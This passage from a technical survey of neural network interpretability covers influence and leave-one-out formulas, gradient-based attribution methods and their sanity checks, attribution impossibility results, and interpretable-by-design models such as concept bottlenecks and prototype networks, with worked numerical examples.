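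OpenAPI needs many queries. For networks that classify images of 784 pixels, it took between 10 and 11 rounds on average, or more than 8,000 queries per image. It also needs precise probabilities. When a model is almost certain, small changes to the input alter the probabilities too little for ordinary computer arithmetic to handle reliably. The method would fail on a service that rounds its probabilities or returns only a label.

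Cong and colleagues also altered up to 200 pixels per image, starting with those that an explanation ranked highest. In most comparisons, altering pixels in the order OpenAPI ranked them changed the predictions more than using the rankings from LIME and three gradient methods, even though the gradient methods had access to the model's parameters.

### Exact leave-one-out formulas

The formulas so far describe the finished model. Cook's correction for least-squares regression instead gives the exact effect of removing a training point. Let the model predict $x_i^\top\theta$ for an input $x_i$ with right answer $y_i$, and let $e_i=y_i-x_i^\top\hat\theta$ be its error on that point after training. The sum $A=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ describes the curvature of the total loss. Removing point $i$ takes $x_ix_i^\top$ out of the curvature, and the parameters change by

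$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta=-(A-x_ix_i^\top)^{-1}x_ie_i=\frac{-A^{-1}x_ie_i}{1-v_i},\qquad v_i=x_i^\top A^{-1}x_i.$$

The numerator on the right is the influence estimate, and $v_i$ is the point's leverage. Leverage is how far the model's prediction for a training point moves when that point's label rises by one. It depends only on the inputs, and the leverages of all points add up to the number of parameters.

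For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, every input is 1 and $A=4$, so each point has a leverage of $\tfrac14$, and changing 10 to 11 raises the mean by a quarter. Dividing by $1-\tfrac14$ corrected the influence estimate from −1.5 to −2. The formula also gives the error on 10 when it is removed, $e_i/(1-v_i)=6/\tfrac34=8$. This matches the direct calculation, since the other three numbers have a mean of 2 and $10-2=8$. A statistician can therefore calculate the error a regression would make on each point if that point were left out of the training data, without retraining.

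Correcting each estimate separately is not enough to give the exact effect of removing a group of points. Removing both 3 and 10 changes the mean by −2.5, but the two influence estimates add up to −1.25, and the corrected ones to about −1.67. A Newton step gives the right answer because it uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining points, which here is half the original, and so divides −1.25 by $\tfrac12$. It is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, but it needs a new inverse matrix for every group. In practice the separate corrections may be good enough. Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training points from five datasets of images, text and sound, and the sums of corrected estimates came close to the results of retraining.

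Logistic regression has no exact formula, because its curvature changes as the parameters move. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) works out how the errors grow in a simplified case with normally distributed features and many more training points than parameters. For a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ training points, removing one random point gives an error of order $d/n^2$ for the Newton step and $d^{3/2}/n^2$ for the influence function, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both errors are small when $n$ is large, but the influence function's error is larger by a factor that grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$.

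### Representer points

Deep networks have no exact leave-one-out formula either, but there is an exact way to divide a network's score among its training points. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, treat the network as a last layer with weights $W$ and everything before it, which turns input $i$ into a list of features $f_i$. The scores are then $Wf_i$. Training must include a penalty $\lambda\|W\|^2$ on the last layer's weights. If training has reached a point where the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero, then

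$$\frac1n\sum_i g_if_i^\top+2\lambda W=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W=\sum_i\alpha_if_i^\top\quad\text{with}\quad\alpha_i=-\frac{g_i}{2\lambda n}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss on training point $i$ with respect to its scores. The scores of a test point with features $f_t$ are therefore $\sum_i\alpha_i\,f_i^\top f_t$. Each term, called the representer value of a training point, is the similarity between that point's features and the test point's, times a weight that is large if the model fits the training point badly. A representer value raises a class score if it is positive and lowers it if negative. The proof requires only a zero gradient, not a convex loss or a minimum.

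A training point's representer value does not predict how the prediction would change if the model were retrained without that point. In the four-number example, adding the penalty $\tfrac12\theta^2$ lowers the estimate from 4 to 2. The representer values of 1, 2, 3 and 10 are −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 2, which add up to 2. The value of 10 equals the whole estimate, so subtracting it leaves 0, but retraining without 10 gives 1 because the values of the other points change too.

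Few networks are trained with the right penalty to a gradient of exactly zero, so Yeh and colleagues retrain an existing network's last layer with the penalty to imitate the original outputs. This took less than a minute for VGG-16, an image network, and the correlation between the original and reconstructed probabilities was almost 1. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that one could regard the method as part of the model's design because it depends on this set-up. It also notes that representer values use only the last layer's features, while influence functions use the whole model.

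Representer values are much faster to compute than influence functions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, influence functions took 267 seconds on average to score all training points for one test image. Representer values took 0.1 seconds, after a one-time retraining step of about 7 seconds. For over 30 percent of the test images, every influence score was exactly zero. Influence scores depend on the slope of the test loss, which is almost zero when a model is right and very confident, whereas representer values are based on the class score.

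Yeh and colleagues also used the method to investigate a network that mislabelled 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training photographs were among those that most lowered the score for "antelope". Each showed an antelope but was labelled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. The researchers concluded that these labels had led the network to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appears beside a larger animal, and suggested cleaning the data or allowing several labels per image. The explanation is plausible, but we cannot tell from the values alone whether removing the four photographs would correct the errors.

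### Where influence functions belong

Koh and Liang write that their method can "estimate in closed-form" the effects of changes to the training data. Their formula is explicit, but it only estimates what retraining would do.

Li and colleagues label both class activation maps and influence functions "Closed-Form or Dependence". For the maps, the two halves of the label fit different versions of the method. The original only rearranges numbers that the network has already computed, while its successor, Grad-CAM, computes additional gradients. Influence functions fit both halves as a single method, because the formula is explicit but evaluating it requires gradients and second derivatives that the model does not compute when it makes a prediction.

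It is more informative to ask what each formula describes and when it is exact.

| Method | What the formula describes | When it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | The finished model: how positions in the last feature maps add up to a class score | One linear layer follows average pooling |
| OpenBox and OpenAPI | The finished model: how the score depends on the input | Inside one linear region |
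| Leave-one-out formula | Training: the parameters without one training point | Linear model with squared error |
| Representer points | The finished model: a class score as a sum over training points | Penalty on the last layer, gradient of zero |
| Influence function | Training: the rate of change as one training point gains weight | Only for a vanishingly small change in weight |

Influence functions and OpenBox both give local explanations, but OpenBox's coefficients are exact up to the edge of the region, and the method shows where that edge is. The influence formula doesn't show where it stops being accurate.

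### Few architectures and many coefficients

The main objection to closed-form methods is that they seldom apply. Li and colleagues' survey labels only two of its nineteen families closed-form, and both also have the label "dependence". Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of analysing complex networks. ReLU image networks such as ResNet are piecewise linear, but today's large language models are not, because their attention layers multiply one function of the input by another.

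Even when a formula exists, it may be of little use. OpenBox returns one coefficient per pixel and class, and Chu and colleagues admit that those for coats and pullovers were "cluttered" and possibly hard to understand. The region where a formula holds can also be very small. In Cong and colleagues' networks, pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and after ten rounds the cube around an image reached at most about 0.002 to either side, less than one step on the usual 256 grey levels. The region may extend much further in some directions, but the coefficients need not hold for any change a person could see.

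To make the coefficients easier to read, Chu and colleagues trained networks with non-negative weights and encouraged most of the weights to be zero. The coefficients then clearly highlighted the collar of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover, and accuracy on test images fell only from 86.8 to 86.7 percent. The same constraints lowered the accuracy of a plain logistic regression from 83.9 to 69.8 percent, so the hidden layers seem to have made up for the restriction. But the network had only 10 hidden units and two classes, so the result is weak evidence about large models. The constraints also have to be imposed during training, so they cannot help someone who needs to explain an existing network.

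Even when nobody reads the exact coefficients, researchers can use them to check approximate methods. Cong and colleagues computed the true coefficients of their networks with OpenBox and compared them with the estimates from two versions of LIME. The version that penalises large coefficients was far off on every dataset. When the altered copies of an image were very close to the original, its linear model predicted the same value for all of them.

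## Explaining a prediction by probing the trained model

Closed-form methods seldom apply, but anyone with access to a trained network can run it on different inputs and compare the outputs. With access to its parameters, they can also differentiate its output. Dependence methods build explanations from these operations. The survey by Li and colleagues classifies ten of its nineteen families of methods solely as dependence methods.

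People often want to know what a model relied on in a particular input, and these methods are meant to answer that question. A doctor, for example, may want to know whether a diagnosis was based on the lung or on a mark on the X-ray. The output depends only on the trained model and the X-ray, so the doctor can test the model directly, even if the training data are private or lost. An influence score would not answer the doctor's question, because it compares the model with others trained on slightly different data.

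### One function, several answers

As an example, the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). Some methods also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the features. Here the baseline is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

The *input gradient* lists the slope of the output with respect to each feature. For this function it is $(x_2,x_1)$, which is (1, 1) at our input, so raising either feature by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01. For an image, the slopes form a saliency map with a score for every pixel.

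*Occlusion* sets one feature at a time to its baseline value of 0. Either change lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the output, because each feature is credited with the whole product. The gradient gives the same scores at this input only by coincidence. At (2, 3), the gradient is (3, 2), but removing either feature lowers the output by 6.

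*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, divides the output among the features. It follows a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

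In the example, the line passes through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where the slope with respect to either feature is $\alpha$. The average slope is ½, so each feature gets a score of ½, and the scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')=1$. This property, called completeness, always holds for integrated gradients, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total rise. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

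Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients for cases where the plain gradient fails. Their example is $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though the feature accounts for the whole change in output from the baseline at $x=0$. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope between 0 and 2, which is ½, by the distance of 2, and so gives the feature a score of 1.

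However, the scores depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with an output near zero, such as a black image. For $x_1x_2$, the point (1, 0) also has an output of zero, but using it as the baseline changes the scores to 0 and 1, because $x_1$ no longer changes along the line. For the same reason, a black pixel always gets a score of zero when the baseline is a black image, even if the model relies on that pixel being black.

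Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Such a proof helps only users who want what the axioms require. Someone who wants to know what happens without $x_1$, for example, needs the answer 1, not ½.

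### Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the network, so that the relevance scores in every layer add up to the same total. The simplest rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Suppose a network computes the product with two units that square their inputs:

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2-\tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

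At (1, 1) the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the first unit receives all the relevance and passes ½ to each feature.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Another way to compute the product is

$$x_1x_2=\tfrac14(2x_1+x_2)^2-x_1^2-\tfrac14x_2^2.$$

Some versions of LRP pass relevance back only through positive contributions. In the second network, all the relevance then goes to the first unit, where $x_1$ contributes twice as much as $x_2$, so the scores are ⅔ and ⅓. The same rule gives ½ and ½ in the first network. Gradients and integrated gradients are the same for both networks because they depend only on the function. The difference in LRP scores is not always a fault, since someone studying how a particular network reaches its output may want scores that reflect its internal steps.

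*Grad-CAM* extends class activation maps to networks without the special last layers that those maps require. It computes the slope of the class score with respect to every position in the last feature maps and averages the slopes over each map. It then multiplies each map by its average slope, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero. In a network that has those special layers, the average slopes are proportional to the final layer's weights, so the result is the class activation map without its negative values. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two positions in a single feature map, then at (1, 1) the average slope is 1 and each position gets a score of 1.

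| Method | Scores at (1, 1) | Question that the scores answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 and 1 | How fast does the output change if this feature changes slightly? |
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | How much does the output fall if the baseline value replaces this feature? |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | What is this feature's share of the difference from the baseline? |
| LRP, first network | ½ and ½ | How much of the output do the network's units pass back to this feature? |
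| Grad-CAM | 1 and 1 | Where do the last feature maps contain evidence for this class? |

### Two meanings of "gradient-based"

Researchers call both integrated gradients and influence functions gradient-based, but the two methods take derivatives with respect to different variables. Suppose the model predicts $\theta x_1x_2$ and training has set $\theta$ to 1. The input gradient measures how the output changes with the features when $\theta$ is held fixed. It is $(\theta x_2,\theta x_1)$, or (1, 1) at our input.

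An influence function holds the inputs fixed and measures how a loss changes with the parameter. If the right answer is $y$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(\theta x_1x_2-y)^2$, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $(\theta x_1x_2-y)x_1x_2$. For $y=3$ this is −2, so a slightly larger $\theta$ would lower the loss. The influence function combines two such gradients using the inverse Hessian, whereas the input gradient uses no training points, right answers or Hessian.

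### Randomisation tests

An edge detector can outline a bird without using a model, so a saliency map that outlines the bird may not explain the model's prediction. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps change when the model does. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, and compared the maps before and after. They used Inception v3 for photographs and smaller networks for digits and clothing. In a second test, on the digits and clothing, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it fitted over 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

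Input gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the bird remained recognisable after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down. The Spearman correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

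The bird stays visible with random weights because integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average slope by its change from the baseline. If the image is a white digit on black and the baseline is black, the background pixels get zero whatever the slopes are, so the digit's shape still shows. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that looking at maps is a poor way to judge them, and that methods failing the tests cannot help debug a model.

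Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. A digit is the only object in its image, so a good map may highlight it for both a trained and a random network. They built tasks in which the correct map was known and should differ from a random network's map. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from a fixed group of five classes determined the label. In their examples, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only that object when the network was trained, and both objects when it was random. Guided Backpropagation therefore passed, but Yona and Greenfeld warned that their modified test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

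Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two problems with using the tests to rank methods. First, maps of pure noise score extremely well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the lake should remain irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. In a network with connections that skip layers, even the class scores after randomising a layer remained correlated with the original scores.

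Binder and colleagues also covered parts of images with blurred patches, in order of each part's score, and measured the effect on the model's output. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the important regions better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse than both under randomisation. Neither reply disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. Together they suggest that passing the test is weak evidence for a method, and that failing it counts against a method only if the randomisation should have changed the map.

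### An impossibility theorem

Even scores that depend on the model may not support the conclusions people draw from them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether people can tell from the scores how the output would change if a feature changed. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both properties.

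A second function shows the difficulty:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12(3x_1-2x_1^2)+\tfrac12(3x_2-2x_2^2).$$

Like $x_1x_2$, $g$ equals 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline, and integrated gradients gives ½ to each feature. But slightly raising $x_1$ from 1 raises the product and lowers $g$, whose slope there is −½. A user therefore can't tell from the positive score which way to change the feature. In a sum like $g$, completeness makes each feature's score equal the change in its term from the baseline to the input, regardless of the slope at the input.

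Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in a flexible enough class of models, any score can occur with any behaviour near the input. If a user relies on the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases, the chance of being right on the worst-case rising model and the chance on the worst-case falling model add up to at most 1, whatever decision rule the user follows. Coin flips achieve the same total. The result does not apply to the plain gradient if the changes in the feature are small enough, because the gradient measures the slope at the input itself.

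The theorem shows that misleading models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. To check whether it does, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They then used the scores to predict the direction of the change in output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Predictions from integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, so they don't show whether a map can identify an important region.

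Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then querying the model many times. In one example with ten features, they show that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect over 90 percent of the models that are sensitive to small changes in those features, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, blame the axioms. They consider methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, give a zero score to features the model ignores, and vary smoothly with the model. They show that, for smooth models, the curvature of the output limits how much these methods' scores can differ from the gradient times the change from the baseline. Because $x_1x_2$ is curved, the gradient times the change gives 1 and 1, while integrated gradients gives ½ and ½.

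Their alternative drops completeness. In its simplest form, a feature's score is the model's average output with that feature fixed and the other ranging from 0 to 1. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), the scores are again ½ and ½, but at (1, ½) they are ½ and ¼, which add up to more than the output of ½. Each score is a clearly defined average, but the scores no longer divide the prediction into shares.

### When the scores are reliable

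Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effects of specified changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included inputs changed in that way. Occlusion covers a patch of the image and measures how the output changes, so it meets the first condition for that patch. But if no training image contained a grey square, it fails the second, and the output may change because the image is unlike the training data rather than because the covered part mattered.

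With language models, the same explanation can pass or fail a test depending on how the test changes the input. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English classification tasks. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest, then compared the remaining signal with what remained when they kept the same number of random words. Some explanations were based on gradients and others on attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word.

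When Basu and Chakraborty deleted all the words an explanation had not picked, the picked words did worse than random words in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Most of those 18 used gradients. For one Llama model, the words picked by attention beat random words 86 percent of the time under deletion, but only 43 percent of the time when the other words were replaced with words from other texts. For a Qwen model on the same task, both tests gave about 77 percent. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using both tests and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence.

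Medical images pose similar problems. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, lists choices that affect such tests, including the size of the altered patches and what replaces them. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) evaluates maps both by altering the images and by comparing the maps with outlines of the target. It adds randomisation tests because a method could do well on both evaluations while largely ignoring the model.

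How a model is trained also affects its gradient maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that ordinary image networks give noisy, diffuse maps. Training on deliberately misleading inputs makes the gradient maps sharper but sometimes unstable, and smoothing the network's feature maps during this training reduces the instability.

Scores for one model may also not apply to the next. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider rankings of features by overall importance. If two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between training runs, unless it leaves the two features tied. The proof, which the authors checked by computer, does not rule out a faithful ranking for one finished model.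 But a lender who retrains a credit model on the same data may have to give applicants a different main reason for a decision.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps can reveal that a model has learned a shortcut. They used 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. One group of networks trained on images with a watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, another on images with the watermark on half of each, and a third on images without it. The first group learned to use the watermark. Its score for telling cats from dogs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

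Five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The watermark's presence in the test image explained over 45 percent of the variation in the importance the maps gave to that area, while the network's group explained at most 3 percent.

The maps may still be right about each network. The third group's score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when the watermark appeared on half of the test images, so the watermark probably affected those networks' outputs even though they had never seen it in training. Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which hide whether the watermark counted towards "dog" or "cat". But the maps looked much the same whether or not a network had learned the watermark as a shortcut, so a developer who sees it highlighted cannot conclude that the network relies on such a shortcut. In this experiment, the drop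 in accuracy revealed the shortcut.

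## Building the explanation into the model during training

Composition methods change how a model is trained so that the explanation becomes part of the model, whereas closed-form and dependence methods explain a model trained only to predict. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that building in the explanation is the right approach for decisions such as bail or medical diagnosis. Rudin's view is that if an interpretable model predicts as well as an opaque one, people should use the interpretable model instead of explaining the opaque one.

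### The case against explaining afterwards

Rudin's main argument is that an explanation perfectly faithful to a model could replace the model, while any other explanation is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90 percent of cases is wrong on the other 10 percent, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

Even an explanation that matched all of a model's predictions could be wrong about how the model makes them. Models that predict reoffending usually rely on age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the datasets Rudin has studied. A rule based on race could therefore reproduce many of a model's predictions even if the model never used race.

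This argument applies mainly to explanations that imitate a model. It does not apply to OpenBox, whose coefficients are exact, or to occlusion, which reports the model's own outputs. Rudin's separate objection to saliency maps is that they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. For one photograph of a husky, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

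If a model computes its prediction from the explanation, the explanation can't differ from what the model used to make the prediction. Li and colleagues call a component built this way "without doubt trustworthy".

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, this model and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false predictions. However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it might be interpretable if its owner published it, so the example is better evidence against secrecy than against neural networks.

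Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. Rudin's theory is that finite data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. Rudin doesn't prove this, and the theory doesn't provide a way to find the simple model.

### Adding interpretability to the loss

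Many of these methods train a model to minimise a sum that Li and colleagues write as

$$L(f(x),y)+\alpha R.$$

Here $L$ is the usual prediction loss, $R$ is a penalty that is large when the model is hard to interpret, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight. For CORELS, $L$ is the share of training points that the rules misclassify and $R$ is the number of rules. With $\alpha=0.01$, a rule stays in the model only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best rule list is very hard in general, but CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

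Other methods restrict the form of the model. An additive model computes

$$f(x)=b+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d),$$

so a user can plot each term as a curve and read off what each feature contributed. In a neural additive model, a small network computes each term. Rudin and colleagues entered an additive model in a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organisers had asked for a black box and an explanation of it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on those data, and the additive model won a prize.

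An additive model can't represent interactions between features, such as the product $x_1x_2$. If its output is 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), it must also be 0 at (1, 1), where the product is 1.

A more flexible design lets each coefficient depend on the whole input, as in $a_1(x)x_1+a_2(x)x_2$. This can compute the product $x_1x_2$ in more than one way. The coefficients could be $x_2$ and 0, or 0 and $x_1$, or $x_2/2$ and $x_1/2$. At (1, 1), the first model gives all the credit to $x_1$, the second gives it all to $x_2$, and the third splits it equally. Each explanation is part of its model's computation, yet the three disagree even though the models compute the same function. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, warn that a separate structure for contributions does not guarantee that the contributions are meaningful, and that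 designers need to add constraints.

One such constraint, in self-explaining neural networks (SENN), keeps each coefficient close to the slope of the output. At (1, 1) the product has a slope of 1 in both directions, but the two coefficients have to add up to 1. They can't both match the slopes exactly, so the network either loses some accuracy or incurs some penalty.

### Concept bottlenecks

Coefficients on pixels mean little to a doctor. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead trained a network $g$ to predict named concepts from the input $x$, and a second function $f$ to predict the label from those concepts alone, so the model's prediction is $f(g(x))$.

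In one of their tasks, the network grades arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists also use. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three concepts, that the second step is

$$\text{grade}=0.2+0.6\times\text{narrowing}+0.5\times\text{bone spurs}+0.3\times\text{calcification}.$$

For one patient, the first network predicts values of 1 for joint-space narrowing, 2 for bone spurs and 0 for calcification. The grade is $0.2+0.6+1.0=1.8$, and more than half of it comes from the spurs. A radiologist looks at the x-ray, sees that the supposed spur is an image artefact, and changes the spur value to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.8. The correction changes this prediction but not the model's parameters, so the network may make the same mistake on the next patient.

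Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the values recorded in the dataset. Correcting two concepts per x-ray lowered the typical error (the root mean square) from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. They did not test the system with practising radiologists, who might choose the wrong concept to correct or make other mistakes.

The second task was to identify 200 species of birds from photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. Koh and colleagues trained the two steps in three ways. The independent version trains $f$ on the true concepts, the sequential version trains it on the concepts $g$ predicts, and the joint version trains both steps together to minimise a weighted sum of the prediction loss and the concept loss.

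| Model | Typical error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, where doctors define the grade using these same concepts. On birds, it reduced accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points.

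The bottleneck also made the bird models less dependent on backgrounds. When the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of scene for training and a different kind for testing, the standard network misidentified 63 percent of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48 percent. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the training images show that concept against many backgrounds.

The explanation covers only the second step. An ordinary image network still predicts the concepts, so a radiologist needs another method to find out why it predicted a bone spur. According to *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), the second step can be a black-box network too. In that case, the user can read and change the concepts but can't see how the model combines them.

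Someone also has to label the concepts in the training data. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a way to avoid this: a language model proposes the concepts, and a separate model scores how well each one matches an image. The scores are continuous, so a user who wants to correct a concept has to decide what score counts as "present".

### Concepts that carry extra information

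A concept value can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for a bone spur in x-rays from one hospital and 0.7 in x-rays from another. A reader sees "spur present" in both cases. But if patients at the first hospital tend to have worse arthritis, the second step can use the difference to improve its predictions. The explanation then shows the arithmetic correctly but misleads the reader about the reason for the prediction, which depends partly on the hospital.

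Leakage also undermines corrections, because setting a concept's value to 1 erases the information hidden in it. Koh and colleagues saw corrections fail when they gave the concept loss very little weight in joint training. The predicted concepts matched their labels less well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error, a problem that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

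Raising accuracy by correcting the bottleneck can be easier than it looks. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the bottleneck is a written caption from which a text classifier predicts the label. For the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong, adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points. This shows that the classifier responds to the caption, but the researchers added the top-ranked concept of the correct class, which is a strong hint about the answer.

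### Prototypes and influential examples

A prototype network explains a prediction by pointing to parts of training images. Rudin describes one for birds, called "This looks like that". During training it picks out typical parts, or prototypes, for each class, such as the head of a blue jay, and learns a measure of similarity between image parts. For a new photograph, it finds the part most similar to each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds the results to get a score for the class. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they are derived from, though harder to train.

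Influence functions also explain predictions using training examples, but they estimate the effect of removing an example and retraining the model. Suppose a photograph gets a score of 1.7 for "sparrow", with 1.2 from a prototype of a head and 0.5 from a prototype of a throat. Deleting the head prototype from the finished network lowers the score by exactly 1.2. Retraining without the photograph that the head came from might hardly change the score, because the network could pick a similar head from another photograph.

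Conversely, a training image that supplies no prototype may still have a large influence, because it helped shape the network's features and its measure of similarity. The prototypes therefore include every example that the final sum uses, but not every example that the model depends on.

People still have to interpret the match. Rudin writes that one prototype "seems to be comparing the bird's head" to a typical head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network provides the two image parts and a similarity score, but doesn't show whether they match in colour, shape or texture.

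Li and colleagues classify prototype methods as proxies, perhaps because they count methods that generate typical images for an existing model as prototype methods. But by their own definition, a network that computes its predictions from prototypes fits better under composition.

### Explanations in words

Li and colleagues count models that write their own explanations as composition methods. Developers train such a model on examples of both answers and explanations, and it learns to produce the two together. But Rudin's argument relies on the explanation matching how the model reaches its answer, and this training doesn't guarantee that. For example, a model can learn to write that a film reviewer found the plot dull while its label for the review depends on the number of stars in the text.

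Madsen and colleagues make the same point about chain-of-thought, the reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. The model can use those steps, but ordinary training does not force it to, so the steps may look sensible even when the model reached its answer another way. An explanation is faithful when the prediction depends on it, and training a model to produce both does not ensure that dependence.

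### A language model with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model with a library of over 33,000 concepts, applies the bottleneck to language. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Its concept module splits the network's final internal state, a list of numbers $h$, into three parts:

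$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon.$$

The first part is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts. The second is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is whatever the first two parts don't cover. The score of each possible next word is the product of $h$ with that word's list of weights, so the score splits into three corresponding parts.

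The training loss has four terms. The first rewards predicting hidden words, and the second rewards matching the concept labels, which a separate program assigned to about 11 billion passages. The third trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones leave out, and the fourth discourages the two groups from overlapping.

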